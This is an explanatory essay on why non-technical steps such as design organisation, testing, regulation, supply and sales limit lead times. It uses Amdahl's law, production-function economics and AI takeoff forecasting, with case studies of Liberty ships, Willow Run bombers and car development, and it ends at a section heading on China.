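# Non-technical bottlenecks on faster technological change: design teams, testing, regulation, imports and sales

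## What the claim says and the arithmetic behind it

Before a new product reaches its users, a team has to design it and build and test prototypes. An authority may have to approve it, suppliers have to deliver the parts, a factory has to make it and somebody has to buy it. A bottleneck is a step that holds back the rest. It is technical if nobody yet knows how to make the product work. A *non-technical bottleneck* still limits speed once people do know, and it comes from organisation, testing, permission, supply or demand.

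Most products face several such limits. The claim is therefore that if only some of the steps get faster, the slow ones will limit overall speed, so a large gain requires most of the steps to speed up together. The measure of speed is *lead time*, the calendar time from the decision to develop a product to its use by customers (or, for a weapon, by soldiers).

### One product, from idea to customer

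Suppose a medium-sized company decides to develop a new infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its engineers have built pumps before, and the physics is long established.

Design takes 18 months, but only part of that time is spent drawing and calculating. The programmers wait for a decision about the motor, the motor group waits for the battery group, and a change that everyone accepted in an afternoon waits three weeks for the next review meeting. These delays come from how the company organized its design team. Prototypes take another 6 months.

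Testing takes 18 months. The company runs pumps day and night to see whether the seals wear out, nurses try the controls in a mock ward, and an outside laboratory with a waiting list checks for radio interference. The regulator then needs 6 months to read the file and ask questions, and the pump doesn't change in that time.

Suppliers and tooling add 6 months. The casing needs moulds, and the pump needs a pressure sensor that only two firms make, both abroad. If their order books are full, or their government restricts exports, the company waits. Sales take another 6 months, because hospitals buy through annual budgets and tenders and have to train their staff. These months count because a pump in a warehouse is not yet in use. The total lead time is 60 months.

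Testing fits the definition of a non-technical bottleneck badly, because it is partly a way of finding out whether the company knows how to make the pump. If the seals fail in the ninth month, the engineers have a technical problem and must redesign them. But even a faultless design would spend a good part of the 18 months in testing, because wear takes time to show, test rigs are scarce and the regulator requires a certain number of hours. It seems sensible to count that time as non-technical and the time spent repairing faults as technical. A schedule that lists only "testing, 18 months" does not separate the two, so testing remains a borderline case.

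In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, and similarly sets apart actions that an AI system cannot bypass by thinking better, such as laboratory experiments, clinical trials, shipping, user interviews and regulatory approval. These actions cause delays in addition to any limit on the thinking itself.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic comes from computing. In the 1960s some designers hoped to gain speed by linking many processors. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, objected that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing work were "data management housekeeping", which apparently had to run in sequence. Even if a specialised machine halved that share, the housekeeping alone would limit overall speed to five to seven times the sequential rate. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential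 speed rose by nearly as much.

The 1967 paper contains no equations; the formula that now carries the name *Amdahl's law* came later. It gives the overall speed-up of a process when only some of its parts become faster. For any number of steps that follow one another it reads

S = 1 / Σ(f_i / s_i)

Here f_i is the share of the original time that step i took, s_i is the factor by which that step has become faster, and S is the speed-up of the whole process. A step that has not changed has s_i = 1. If the whole process originally took time T, step i took f_i·T and now takes f_i·T/s_i, so S is T divided by the sum of the new times.

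The blogger evnm gives a kitchen example in *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*. A cook chops vegetables for 15 minutes and roasts them for 45. Ready-cut vegetables reduce the chopping to one minute, a fifteenfold speed-up, but dinner still takes 46 minutes instead of 60. The formula gives an overall speed-up of 1/(0.25/15 + 0.75/1), or about 1.3.

For the pump, design and testing each have a share of 0.3 and the other four steps have 0.1 each.

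| What gets faster | New lead time (months) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 1 |
| Design, tenfold | 43.8 | 1.37 |
| Design, to no time at all | 42 | 1.43 |
| Every step, twofold | 30 | 2 |
| Everything except testing, tenfold | 22.2 | 2.7 |
| Everything except sales, tenfold | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Every step, tenfold | 6 | 10 |

Making design ten times faster saves the company little more than 15 months. Doubling the speed of every step saves far more than eliminating design time entirely. If every step except testing becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes 22.2 months. Testing takes 18 of those months, so speeding up the other steps further can save at most 4.2 months.

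The formula also gives an exact condition for a large speed-up. The terms f_i/s_i must add up to 1/S, so none of them can exceed 1/S. Each step must therefore accelerate by at least its own share times the target, and by more if any other step still takes time. For a tenfold gain, design and testing must each become more than three times faster. The short steps need less acceleration, but none can stay as it was, because a single six-month step would take up the entire new schedule. This is the sense in which "most" steps have to accelerate. How many depends on the target, and a 20% gain can come from one step alone.

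The overall speed-up is a weighted harmonic mean of the separate speed-ups, an average in which low values count heavily. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026), a guide to averaging computer performance, shows the effect with two examples. With two parts of equal weight, making one ten times faster has the same effect on the mean as making both 1.8 times faster. With ten parts of equal weight, making one infinitely fast raises the mean by 11%.

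*Pass-through* is the share of the gain in one step that reaches the finished result, and it shrinks as the step improves. At first, making the pump's design 1% faster shortens the lead time by about 0.3%. Once design is ten times faster, it takes up only 4% of the lead time, and making it another 1% faster shortens the lead time by about 0.04%.

In *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on AI in chip design, Wang (2026) cites an announcement by Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, of up to fiftyfold acceleration in one selected workflow. Wang points out that this does not mean chips are delivered faster by the same factor. In Wang's hypothetical example, generating a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time, so a twentyfold faster generator would speed up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25.

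### Where the simple formula misleads

This form of Amdahl's law holds when steps run strictly one after another and each involves a fixed amount of work. Real projects depart from this in several ways, not all of which help the company.

Steps can overlap. Suppose the company orders its moulds and sensors during the last six months of testing, and opens talks with hospitals during the regulator's review. The lead time falls from 60 months to 48, although no single step has become faster. Starting a later step before an earlier one is finished is called *concurrency*. But if a test in month 40 exposes a flaw in the casing, the company has to scrap the moulds and pay for new ones.

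Overlap also changes which steps affect the lead time. The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and only shortening this chain shortens the lead time. In the 48-month schedule, tooling runs alongside testing, so faster tooling saves no time. Approval and sales now occupy the same six months. If approval were ten times faster, taking under three weeks, the lead time would still be 48 months because the hospitals would not have finished their tenders. Both steps have to get faster to shorten it, whereas under the simple formula, making either step ten times faster would by itself save 5.4 months. "Real workflows are not serial", as Wang puts it, and finishing a result sooner saves no time if it was already waiting for a compulsory review. Working out how much time a faster step saves therefore requires the dates and dependencies of the tasks as well as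 their durations.

Some work can also disappear. The company built two rounds of prototypes under the old schedule because simulation was poor or engineers' time was expensive. If design becomes cheap, it may be worth doing twice as much of it to reach the test rig with fewer faults. The formula takes the amount of work in each step as given, and to that extent it is too pessimistic. How much work the company can cut depends on who requires it. The company can drop its own second prototype whenever it chooses, but a test that the regulator requires stays until the regulator changes its mind. Bottlenecks also don't have to last. Amdahl conceded that in the history of computers "the successive obstacles have been hurdled", though it was hard to foresee how.

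People also confuse lead time with *throughput*, the number of products or units that come out per month. A company with ten design teams and ten sets of rigs can develop ten pumps side by side. It then brings out one every six months on average, but each has still taken five years. Liang uses Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's, to make a related point about AI, that people can use the extra capacity to take on more routine problems in the same time without finishing a given one sooner. Higher throughput benefits a hospital that can now choose among ten pumps, but it doesn't help someone who needs an answer to a new threat this year.

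Higher output in an early step can even lengthen the lead time. Wang's condition for avoiding this is that the number of new candidates per month, times the share that gets checked, times the work each check takes, divided by the number of checkers, stays below 1. Say the company has four test rigs and each design takes up one for a month. Three designs a month keep the rigs busy three quarters of the time. If better software lets the designers send six, the queue grows by two every month. After a year, 24 designs are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait half a year for a rig. The company can prevent this by adding rigs or being more selective about which designs it tests.

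Offices have the same problem. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, describes software engineers who now produce work far faster than their colleagues in product planning, design, legal affairs and security.

### The economists' version

Economists put the same idea in terms of quantities. A production function is a formula that gives the output obtainable from given inputs, and the version in common use here has a constant elasticity of substitution:

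Y = (Σ a_i · X_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, X_i is the quantity of input i, and a_i is its weight, where the weights add up to 1. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are *complements*, or weak links. More of one adds little to output without more of the other, so the scarce input caps output.

If two inputs, such as design work and testing work, have equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1 and the function becomes Y = 1/(0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂). With one unit of each, output is 1. Raising design to ten units while testing stays at one raises output to about 1.8. As design grows without limit, 0.5/X₁ approaches zero and output approaches 2, double its starting level. At this elasticity the function has the same form as Amdahl's law, which uses speeds in place of quantities and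 time shares in place of weights.

Output has a ceiling at any elasticity below 1 because the exponent is negative, so as an input grows, its term in the sum shrinks towards zero. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the function becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, Y = X₁^0.5 · X₂^0.5. A hundredfold increase in one input then multiplies output by ten, and a further hundredfold increase multiplies it by ten again. Returns diminish, but output has no ceiling. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) uses this form for an economy of mental and physical work. If computers do the mental half and the supply of physical labour stays fixed, output keeps growing at half the growth rate of computing. Above 1, the exponent is positive, and the company could in principle do without the scarce input.

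The limit on output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between inputs. With two equal inputs, one of them unlimited, output can rise to at most 1.35 times its original level at an elasticity of 0.3, about 5 times at 0.7, and 512 times at 0.9, so an elasticity a little below 1 does not constrain output in practice.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between the tasks that make up production in the United States. Their evidence is indirect and comes partly from studies of how easily machines replace labour, which mostly find elasticities below 1. A survey of many estimates arrives at 0.3, and individual papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as an upper bound, because firms that swap workers for machines also change which tasks the machines do. They also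 note that a chip today holds some 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of income that American businesses pay for computing fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This fits an elasticity below 1, which implies that an input's share of income falls as the input becomes more abundant.

This is respectable evidence about whole industries, but it does not show that designing and testing a pump, or anything else, are related in the same way. For software, though, researchers have measured an elasticity in the work itself.

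Jones and Tonetti also calculate that American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had improved as fast as they really did but stayed confined to the tasks they already did in 1950. Most of the gains came from extending machines to more tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large benefits.

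The two-input example leaves out the possibility that people move to the bottleneck, which raises the ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the most research that L researchers could produce with unlimited computing as L·(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where α stands for AI capability and σ is the elasticity. If α is read as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and both α and σ are one half, the limit is four times the original output instead of two. The researchers whose tasks AI has taken over join the others, which doubles the scarce input. A company can likewise retrain designers as test engineers, but it cannot reassign them to the regulator.

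### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

The same arithmetic applies to AI itself. A rapid transition to very powerful AI systems is usually called a "takeoff". *Capability takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of intellectual tasks to doing nearly all of them. *Impact takeoff* is the period in which AI's effect on the economy and the physical world rises steeply.

The distinction comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson's first period starts when AI could readily automate 20% of intellectual tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that the necessary changes to workflows would be profitable and that organisations could make them within a year if they gave them priority, so the definition leaves out most of the delays the pump ran into. According to the summary on the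 website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, the model ignores lags between developing AI and deploying it, and its median for this period is about three years, with a tenth of the simulations below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

Davidson suggests other measures for impact, such as the time annual world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Because of weak links, unlimited intellectual labour in the model raises output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay fixed. Impact can therefore lag well behind capability, for instance if regulation and safety concerns keep advanced systems out of use and ease only over decades. Impact can also rise more abruptly than capability if adoption delays get shorter as the systems improve.

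Forecasters care about the speed of takeoff because a fast one leaves little time to notice warning signs and respond, and because economic statistics may show the change only long after dangerous capabilities exist. They also disagree about how fast it will be. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were already arguing about this in 2008. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between AI researchers' high growth expectations and economists' low ones largely to weak links.

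## American ships and bombers, 1940–1945: speeding up every step at once

Between 1940 and 1945, the United States government tried to speed up nearly every step of making ships and aircraft at once. It settled on designs, paid for shipyards and factories, directed steel and machine tools to them, and promised to buy what they made. Under Amdahl's law, this should achieve far more than speeding up a single step. The effort produced the Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel, and the B-24 bombers that the Ford Motor Company built at Willow Run in Michigan.

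### Starting from a ship that already existed

By 1940 German submarines were sinking British merchant ships faster than British yards could replace them. That autumn a British mission crossed the Atlantic to order 60 ships, bringing plans for a slow tramp steamer, a cargo ship without a fixed route (Bourneuf 1990, *Workhorse of the Fleet*). On 3 January 1941 President Roosevelt announced an American programme of 200 similar ships. Admiral Emory Land, who chaired the US Maritime Commission, the agency in charge, had advised against it two months earlier. He expected new yards to bring waste and disappointment, and wanted ships that would last 20 years.

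The Commission still had to choose a design. Within days its staff drew an alternative with straighter lines, so the yards would have fewer plates to bend. Most people at a meeting on 8 January preferred it. William Gibbs, whose firm Gibbs & Cox was already redrawing the British plans for American yards, warned that a new design would delay construction. Others replied that faster building later would make up for the lost time. Admiral Vickery, the Commission's vice chairman, chose the British design. It needed only slightly more labour, and nobody had tried the alternative hull at sea.

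The Commission accepted a ship that was a little harder to build in order to skip most of the design and testing. A yard laid the first keel on 30 April 1941 and delivered the first ship on 30 December, just under twelve months after Roosevelt's announcement. Roosevelt had asked for 200 ships by the end of 1942, and the yards delivered 544.

Adapting the borrowed design took work because British firms left many details to their workers' habits. Gibbs & Cox, with a staff of about a thousand, had to specify those details, and about 80 drawings of the engine became about 550. The design was also not fully proven. It descended from economical steamers that British builders had refined with model tests during the Depression, but a California yard laid its first keel to the mission's plans four months before the first British ship of exactly that design was launched.

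The choice also eased supply. The Navy needed the country's turbines, so the Liberty ship had an old-fashioned piston steam engine, which more factories could make and retired engineers knew how to run. Its boilers could be taken apart for transport by rail. In December 1940, Land had listed the likely bottlenecks as managers, skilled shipbuilders, machine tools, forgings, castings, boiler plate and steel. The government set aside $36 million for new yards, and Gibbs & Cox bought materials for all of them so the yards didn't bid against one another.

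### From 236 days to 42

Bourneuf reproduces monthly averages of the time from laying a ship's keel to completing it.

| Month | Yards | Ships completed | Average days per ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 2 | 2 | 236 |
| June 1942 | 9 | 51 | 122 |
| December 1942 | 12 | 82 | 55 |
| June 1943 | 15 | 115 | 56 |
| December 1943 | 12 | 118 | 42 |
| August 1944 | 9 | 50 | 62 |

The yards' best sustained pace was 42 to 43 days per ship, which they held across 411 ships from September to December 1943. In November 1942, a yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* only four days and fifteen and a half hours after laying its keel. This was a stunt that took everyday methods to an extreme, and no yard routinely built at anything like that rate.

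The main methods were welding and prefabrication. Workers welded large sections of the ship on the ground, often under better conditions than on the slipway, the sloping berth from which a ship is launched. Cranes then lifted the sections into place. The *Peary* contained about 250,000 items, but the crew on the slipway had to lift only 97 pieces. Workers had finished nearly three quarters of the welding before they laid the keel.

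This is also why the averages in the table understate how long the yards took to build a ship. They count from keel laying, and prefabrication moved work to before that date. The naval history blog Naval Gazing, in *Liberty Ships Part 3*, puts the full time for an average ship in 1943 at about 85 days: 35 for making sections, 40 on the slipway and 10 for fitting out. A customer would therefore have waited about 85 days for a particular ship, rather than 42.

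For the programme as a whole, though, time on the slipway mattered more, because slipways were scarce. According to Naval Gazing (2021), planners in early 1942 wanted to cut that time to 60 days, so that each slipway could launch six ships a year. At 40 days, it could launch nine. Prefabrication therefore raised throughput more than it shortened the lead time of a single ship.

The yards built faster partly by using more labour. British yards put about 336,000 hours of direct labour into a ship of this kind. The first ships that American and Canadian yards built for the British mission took about 600,000 hours, and even the California yard only got down to 375,000. A welded ship needed less steel than a riveted one but more work.

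### How much of the gain was learning

Economists have long treated the Liberty yards as a standard case of learning by doing, in which repeating a job raises productivity. The monthly averages alone can't establish this, because workers built the first ships in unfinished yards, and equipment improved as they gained experience. Across wartime military products, accumulated experience accounts for only about half of the fall in unit costs, and the rest follows a trend over time that did not depend on how much a plant had already made.

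The economist Thompson went back to the yards' records in the National Archives and attributed part of their apparent learning to added capital and part to lower quality. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, then re-estimated how quickly the yards lost know-how, for instance when trained workers left. Earlier researchers had found rapid losses, but Thompson found much lower rates, which "may well be zero".

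Given that result, lost skill is unlikely to explain why average building times rose again in 1944. A change in the mix of yards is a better explanation. The Oregon yard, which averaged 45 days over its whole run, completed 197 Liberty ships in 1943 and only 11 in 1944. A slower yard at Providence, Rhode Island, averaged 209 days over its 11 ships. All the yards worked from the same basic design, so the fivefold gap between Providence and the best yard also shows how much building time depended on management, equipment and the local workforce.

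### Cracked hulls

The drop in quality caused ships to crack. A Navy board examined the records of 2,993 welded merchant ships, most of them Liberties, and found fractures in 432. According to Bourneuf, many of the fractures were minor, but 20 ships had cracks right across the main deck and five broke in two.

Several causes combined to crack the hulls. The hatches had square corners, which concentrated stress that a riveted ship could tolerate but an all-welded one could not. The steel turned brittle in the cold, and hurried or badly ordered welding left stresses locked into the hull. Heavy cargoes and winter seas added to the strain. The design had a good record only in riveted form, and the Americans switched to welding without a long trial. Each ship went through short sea trials, which could not show how it would hold up through a North Atlantic winter. In 1945 the authorities recommended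 rounded hatch corners and riveted joints at critical seams.

A year of trials with a few welded ships would probably have exposed the problem, because the conditions that caused it were common. But the Allies lost 6.4 million tons of merchant shipping in the first half of 1942 alone, by Naval Gazing's count. Five broken ships out of almost 3,000 were a small loss by comparison, though not for their crews. Skipping the trials made sense only because of the emergency, and because the fault was rare and the yards could repair it on ships already in service.

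### A buyer for the aircraft

The first bottleneck in aircraft production was getting manufacturers to sign contracts. In June 1940 Congress lowered the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They also feared that peace would leave them with empty plants, which tax law then allowed them to write off only over 16 to 20 years. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33 aircraft seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000.

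In October Congress replaced the limit with a tax on excess profits and let firms write off new plants in five years. Private lenders still held back, so the government built many of the plants itself and paid almost 90% of the cost of expanding the industry. British and French orders had already financed new factory space in 1939 and 1940, and may have brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year. The industry roughly doubled its floor space during 1940. Much of the wartime speed therefore came from decisions made before the United States entered the war.

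Money could not buy everything the aircraft industry needed to expand. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 each at the end of 1943. *The Production Record*, another chapter of The Army Air Forces in World War II, cites a study that ranks the time needed to build up and train management among the main limits on the expansion.

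### Willow Run

Although Ford had more experience of assembly lines than any aircraft maker, its Willow Run bomber plant took about three years to reach full output. Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941. The first bomber from the plant flew on 15 May 1942, according to Business Insider, but the first B-24 left the assembly line on 1 October 1942, according to Assembly Magazine. The May aircraft was presumably built largely by hand, outside normal production. By the end of December the line had completed only 56 bombers, and critics called the plant "Will it Run?". By early 1944 it was producing a bomber an hour.

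Tooling accounts for much of the wait. Before the war, skilled mechanics adjusted an aircraft's parts until they fitted as they assembled it. Ford wanted parts that fitted without adjustment, so it needed a great many dies and fixtures, each shaped for a particular part. According to Jalopnik's *How Detroit's Aircraft Production Dream Crashed And Burned*, a B-24 had 1.25 million parts, and Ford redesigned it so that workers could assemble it in smaller portions. Ford could not have reached its later hourly rate without this preparation.

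Ford also had trouble finding workers, because the plant stood among fields some 30 miles from Detroit, with little housing nearby, and the armed forces were drafting young men. Ford eventually employed 42,000 people there. Women made up about 35% of the workforce at its peak, according to the Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

Then the Army Air Forces kept changing the aircraft. Crews in combat asked for more guns, armour and fuel, and a bomber for hunting submarines needed different equipment from one for raids on Germany. A workshop of mechanics can absorb such changes fairly easily, but on Ford's line a change to one part could make a finished die useless and hold up everything behind it. Ford's managers gave this explanation to Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war production, but he was not satisfied.

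Truman may have expected too much. USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II* recounts that William Knudsen, the president of General Motors who joined the government to organise war production, thought industry would need 18 months to tool up and another 18 to reach peak output. Willow Run took about that long for each stage. Ford did start production later than most other airframe manufacturers, but many of them already had plants and trained people. By Knudsen's figures, the hope of large numbers in 1942 was unrealistic.

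### Freezing the design

The manufacturers had asked the government in 1940 to stop changing its designs. A design freeze, a date after which nobody may alter the product, had worked for the Liberty ship because a cargo ship did not have to outfight an enemy. For combat aircraft, a complete freeze turned out to be "an illusion", in the words of the official history.

As a compromise, the Air Forces had factories keep building a standard version while separate modification centres altered the finished aircraft. The first centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and 28 operated at one time or another. *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (General Aviation News, 2020) gives the example of the B-17G heavy bomber. Engineers had devised a tail gun with a better view and a wider field of fire, but the first B-17Gs left Boeing's Seattle plant with the type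 introduced in 1941. The centres could fit improvements until the factory was ready to build them in.

This kept the assembly lines moving, but their output overstates how many aircraft were ready for combat. Willow Run's peak rate was one bomber every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford, and many of its bombers went straight to other factories for updates before the Air Forces would accept them. At their busiest, the American centres employed more than 45,000 people. By 1944 two depots in Britain, with about 28,000 men, were devoting most of their resources to the same kind of work. The Air Forces did not risk slowing the lines to build in more of the changes until that summer, when they were assured of enough aircraft. According to *The Production Record*, they could not have reduced the modification work much earlier without unacceptable delays.

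### What pressure did to productivity

Existing manufacturers also became much more efficient. At Consolidated's San Diego plant, the labour in a B-24 airframe fell from 24,800 hours in January 1943 to 14,500 a year later. The cause of the gain is unclear from such figures, since large orders may force a plant to improve or may go to plants that are already good.

Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, separates the two using newly digitised records of American aircraft plants, broken down by production line. The study relies on changes in military strategy. If commanders decide they need more long-range bombers, a bomber plant gets larger orders whether or not it is well run. Ilzetzki compares how productivity then changed on lines making aircraft for different military roles. Productivity here means the number of aircraft made from a given amount of labour, capital and materials,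 so higher prices cannot inflate it.

Larger orders raised productivity, chiefly in plants that were already short of capacity. Those plants changed their production methods, passed work to outside firms and tried to reduce absenteeism, while plants with slack could use their spare capacity. An early version of Ilzetzki's paper, presented in July 2021, puts the gain at 0.2% for every 1% increase in demand.

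This is better evidence than the older learning curves, which Ilzetzki describes as mostly showing a correlation between productivity and past sales. The effect of pressure on productivity is valuable but fairly small. If it held for large changes, doubling orders would raise productivity by about 15%, and the rest of the extra output would have to come from more workers, machines and materials, which the government still had to provide.

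### More aircraft, but no quick new ones

American factories built about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, fewer than half of them military, and more than 96,000 military aircraft in 1944. The time it took to bring a new type of aircraft from design into combat did not fall on a comparable scale.

The Army ordered the B-24 in March 1939. Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant* dates its first flight to that December and its entry into service to 1941, a lead time of about two years. Most of the development work preceded the American war effort, and the bomber was already flying when Ford began preparing the Willow Run plant to build it.

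The B-29, a larger bomber with pressurised cabins, took longer. The Army asked manufacturers for such an aircraft in early 1940. Boeing first flew it in September 1942, and it first went into combat in June 1944, more than four years after the request. In those four years Ford designed, built and filled a factory for the older bomber.

The comparison needs care because the B-29, especially its engines, was technically much harder to develop. Without its high priority, it might have taken even longer. The government also overlapped the steps, a practice known as concurrency. It ordered the aircraft in quantity before the first one had flown, and much of the B-29's service testing took place in combat. Modification centres then had to fix faults that a slower programme would have found earlier. The centre at Birmingham, Alabama, employed 8,000 to 9,000 people and spent most of its capacity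 on the B-29.

Nearly everything that accelerated sharply in these years was therefore the production of things that designers had largely finished. The Liberty ship had a lead time of one year because its designers had done most of their work in Britain in the 1930s. This matters when using wartime growth as a guide to AI-driven industry.

### What it cost

The aircraft programme cost almost $45 billion, about a quarter of American spending on munitions. The war also limited what civilians could buy. Car factories stopped making cars for private buyers in early 1942, and the government rationed petrol, tyres, sugar and meat.

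The government also speeded up supply by suspending civilian production. Many small firms with good customers in the car industry had declined to make aircraft parts in 1940 and 1941, but they became available once their ordinary business was gone. By January 1942 some aircraft companies were subcontracting half their work, and over the whole war subcontractors made roughly 30% of airframes by weight.

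Even so, the government could not speed up every programme at once. By Bourneuf's figures, shipbuilding needed more than 1.5 million additional workers and its suppliers needed at least another million. At the same time, the armed forces were trying to recruit ten million people. Ships also competed with other munitions for steel, copper, machine tools and engines. The planners eased the bottlenecks in their highest-priority programmes partly by creating shortages elsewhere.

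The economist J. W. Mason argues in *Guns and Ice Cream* that firms quickly turned much of the wartime plant to civilian use when the fighting stopped. Civilian output rose by about a third in 1946 alone, which he thinks would have been impossible without factories and equipment built for the war.

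## Car development from the 1980s to 2026: reorganising the design team

American factories in the Second World War built enormous numbers of aircraft without bringing new types into service much faster. Car companies have since made more progress on the harder problem of developing new models quickly. In the 1980s a Western manufacturer needed about five years to develop a new model, and the fastest Chinese manufacturers now need two years or less. Much of the gain came from changing who designs a car and in what order they work.

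### Twenty-nine new cars

Clark, Chew and Fujimoto (1987), in *Product Development in the World Auto Industry*, compared 29 projects at 20 companies that brought cars to market between 1980 and 1987. Each produced an entirely new model or a redesign in which more than half the parts were new. The companies had all built similar cars before, and there was little doubt that the new ones would work, so differences in the projects' lead times mostly reflect non-technical bottlenecks.

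| | Japan | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Average lead time (months) | 42.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Shortest and longest (months) | 35–51 | 50–77 | 46–97 |
| Engineering hours per project (millions) | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| The same, if the team had designed every part itself (millions) | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Engineers and technicians per project | 485 | 903 | 904 |

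Lead time here runs from the first work on the concept to the car's launch. The Japanese companies took about two thirds as long as the others and used a third of the engineering hours, so their speed did not come from hiring more engineers.

The gap arose partly because the Japanese sample included three tiny models sold mostly at home, and because Japanese suppliers did more of the design work. After Clark and colleagues adjusted for size, price, body styles and the share of parts designed in-house, the Japanese lead shrank from 20 months to 12.5. The companies also chose which project to submit and tended to pick a success, so the figures compare successful projects rather than typical ones.

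Japanese cars were developed faster and were at least as good as their competitors, judging by trade reviews and defect rates. The factories also had less trouble with the new designs. Japanese companies took one month on average to get from the start of production to the start of sales, compared with two months in Europe and four in the United States.

### How the Japanese companies saved a year

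A car's outer panels need dies, the heavy steel forms that press sheet metal into doors and wings. Dies take a long time to design and cut, and any delay in making them delays the whole project. American and European companies waited for the first prototype before designing the dies and for the last prototype before cutting them. Japanese companies began both steps earlier.

This is called concurrency, and the risk is that a late change to a door ruins an expensive die. The Japanese companies limited that risk by letting the two groups of engineers talk constantly. Body engineers typically released their drawings in three stages, so the die engineers could start with the shapes least likely to change and warn the body engineers about shapes that would be hard to press. American companies also overlapped the steps somewhat, but relied more on formal releases and large meetings. Changes accounted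 for 30–50% of the cost of their body dies, compared with 10–20% in Japan. Half of the American projects reached the market late, but only a sixth of the Japanese ones did. Japanese projects with more overlap tended to have shorter lead times, but this was not true of the others.

Japanese companies also left more of the design to suppliers. The carmaker specified what a part had to do and how much space it could occupy, and the supplier worked out the details. Measured by cost, suppliers did all or most of the detailed design for 70% of the parts in the Japanese projects, 46% in Europe and 19% in the United States. This let many firms work in parallel. Clark and colleagues estimated that moving another fifth of the engineering into the project team added about eight months to a project.

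The third difference was the project leader's authority. Some European companies had no project manager at all, and the heads of the body, chassis and other departments made decisions among themselves. Most projects had a coordinator with little power over the content of the car. Four had what the researchers call a "heavyweight" manager, who was as senior as the department heads, dealt directly with their engineers and was responsible for the whole car from concept to market. Those four teams were small, and they finished about nine months sooner than teams with a weak coordinator, other things being equal. But there were only four such projects, most of them Japanese, and once the researchers also allowed for region, they could no longer distinguish the leader's effect on lead time from chance.

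Japanese companies were also quicker at making the dies themselves. *製品開発の組織能力* (Nobeoka and Fujimoto, 2004) covers 74 projects launched between 1980 and 1998. The dies for the body's side panel are among the slowest to make. Japanese companies took 16 to 17 months from casting these dies to selling the car, and Western companies took 24.

Western companies copied much of this. *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry* (Ellison, Clark and colleagues, 1995) reports that American and European firms had narrowed the gap by the early 1990s by changing how they used suppliers, managed projects and overlapped phases. The gap then widened again. By the late 1990s Western carmakers left about as much design to suppliers as Japanese carmakers did, but this did not reduce their engineering hours. The Japanese had meanwhile begun bringing suppliers' engineers into their own offices, more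 than 1,600 of them at one company, because the main parts now had to be designed together at the start of a project.

### Better software, similar lead times

Computers explain little of the difference in lead time between regions. In the 1980s engineers at all the companies already relied heavily on computer-aided design. By the late 1990s American firms drew practically all their parts in three dimensions, while Japanese firms did so for about half. Western firms also had more detailed crash simulations. Yet Nobeoka and Fujimoto put the lead time for a standard car in those years at about 45 months for Japanese firms and more than 55 for Western firms.

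The reason is how engineers used the software. Japanese teams ran their first crash simulations within months of starting to lay out the vehicle, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*. The models were probably crude, but they exposed conflicts while changes were still cheap. Western teams started months later and gave more of the work to software specialists, so each question had to pass between two groups. One Japanese manager told Nobeoka and Fujimoto that flat drawings pinned around the walls of a room had been enough for his team, as long as everyone concerned checked them seriously.

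Simulation didn't get rid of physical prototypes either. Some companies built fewer. Mazda made an estimated 250 for one new model, 20% below its earlier level, according to WardsAuto's *Shrinking Time*. But the average number per project in Nobeoka and Fujimoto's sample rose from 83 in the early 1990s to 188 in the late 1990s. Safety and environmental rules had become stricter, which gave companies more to test. Some engineers also distrusted the simulations, and when managers paid for more simulation, their teams built extra prototypes to check the results. Without simulation, the number might have risen even more.

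Japanese manufacturers told WardsAuto that they had halved their engineering time since the start of the decade, and several cars now went on sale about 20 months after managers approved the styling. But the full lead time of a standard Japanese car only fell from about 50 months to 45, because the companies had used much of the time saved to approve the styling later, when they had a better idea of what buyers would want.

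A car's measured development time depends heavily on the starting point. Toyota's Ipsum minivan took 15½ months from the design freeze but four years from the first concept. If Toyota's engineers had worked twice as fast after the freeze, buyers would have had the car less than eight months sooner, and development as a whole would have been about 1.2 times as fast.

### Two years or less in China

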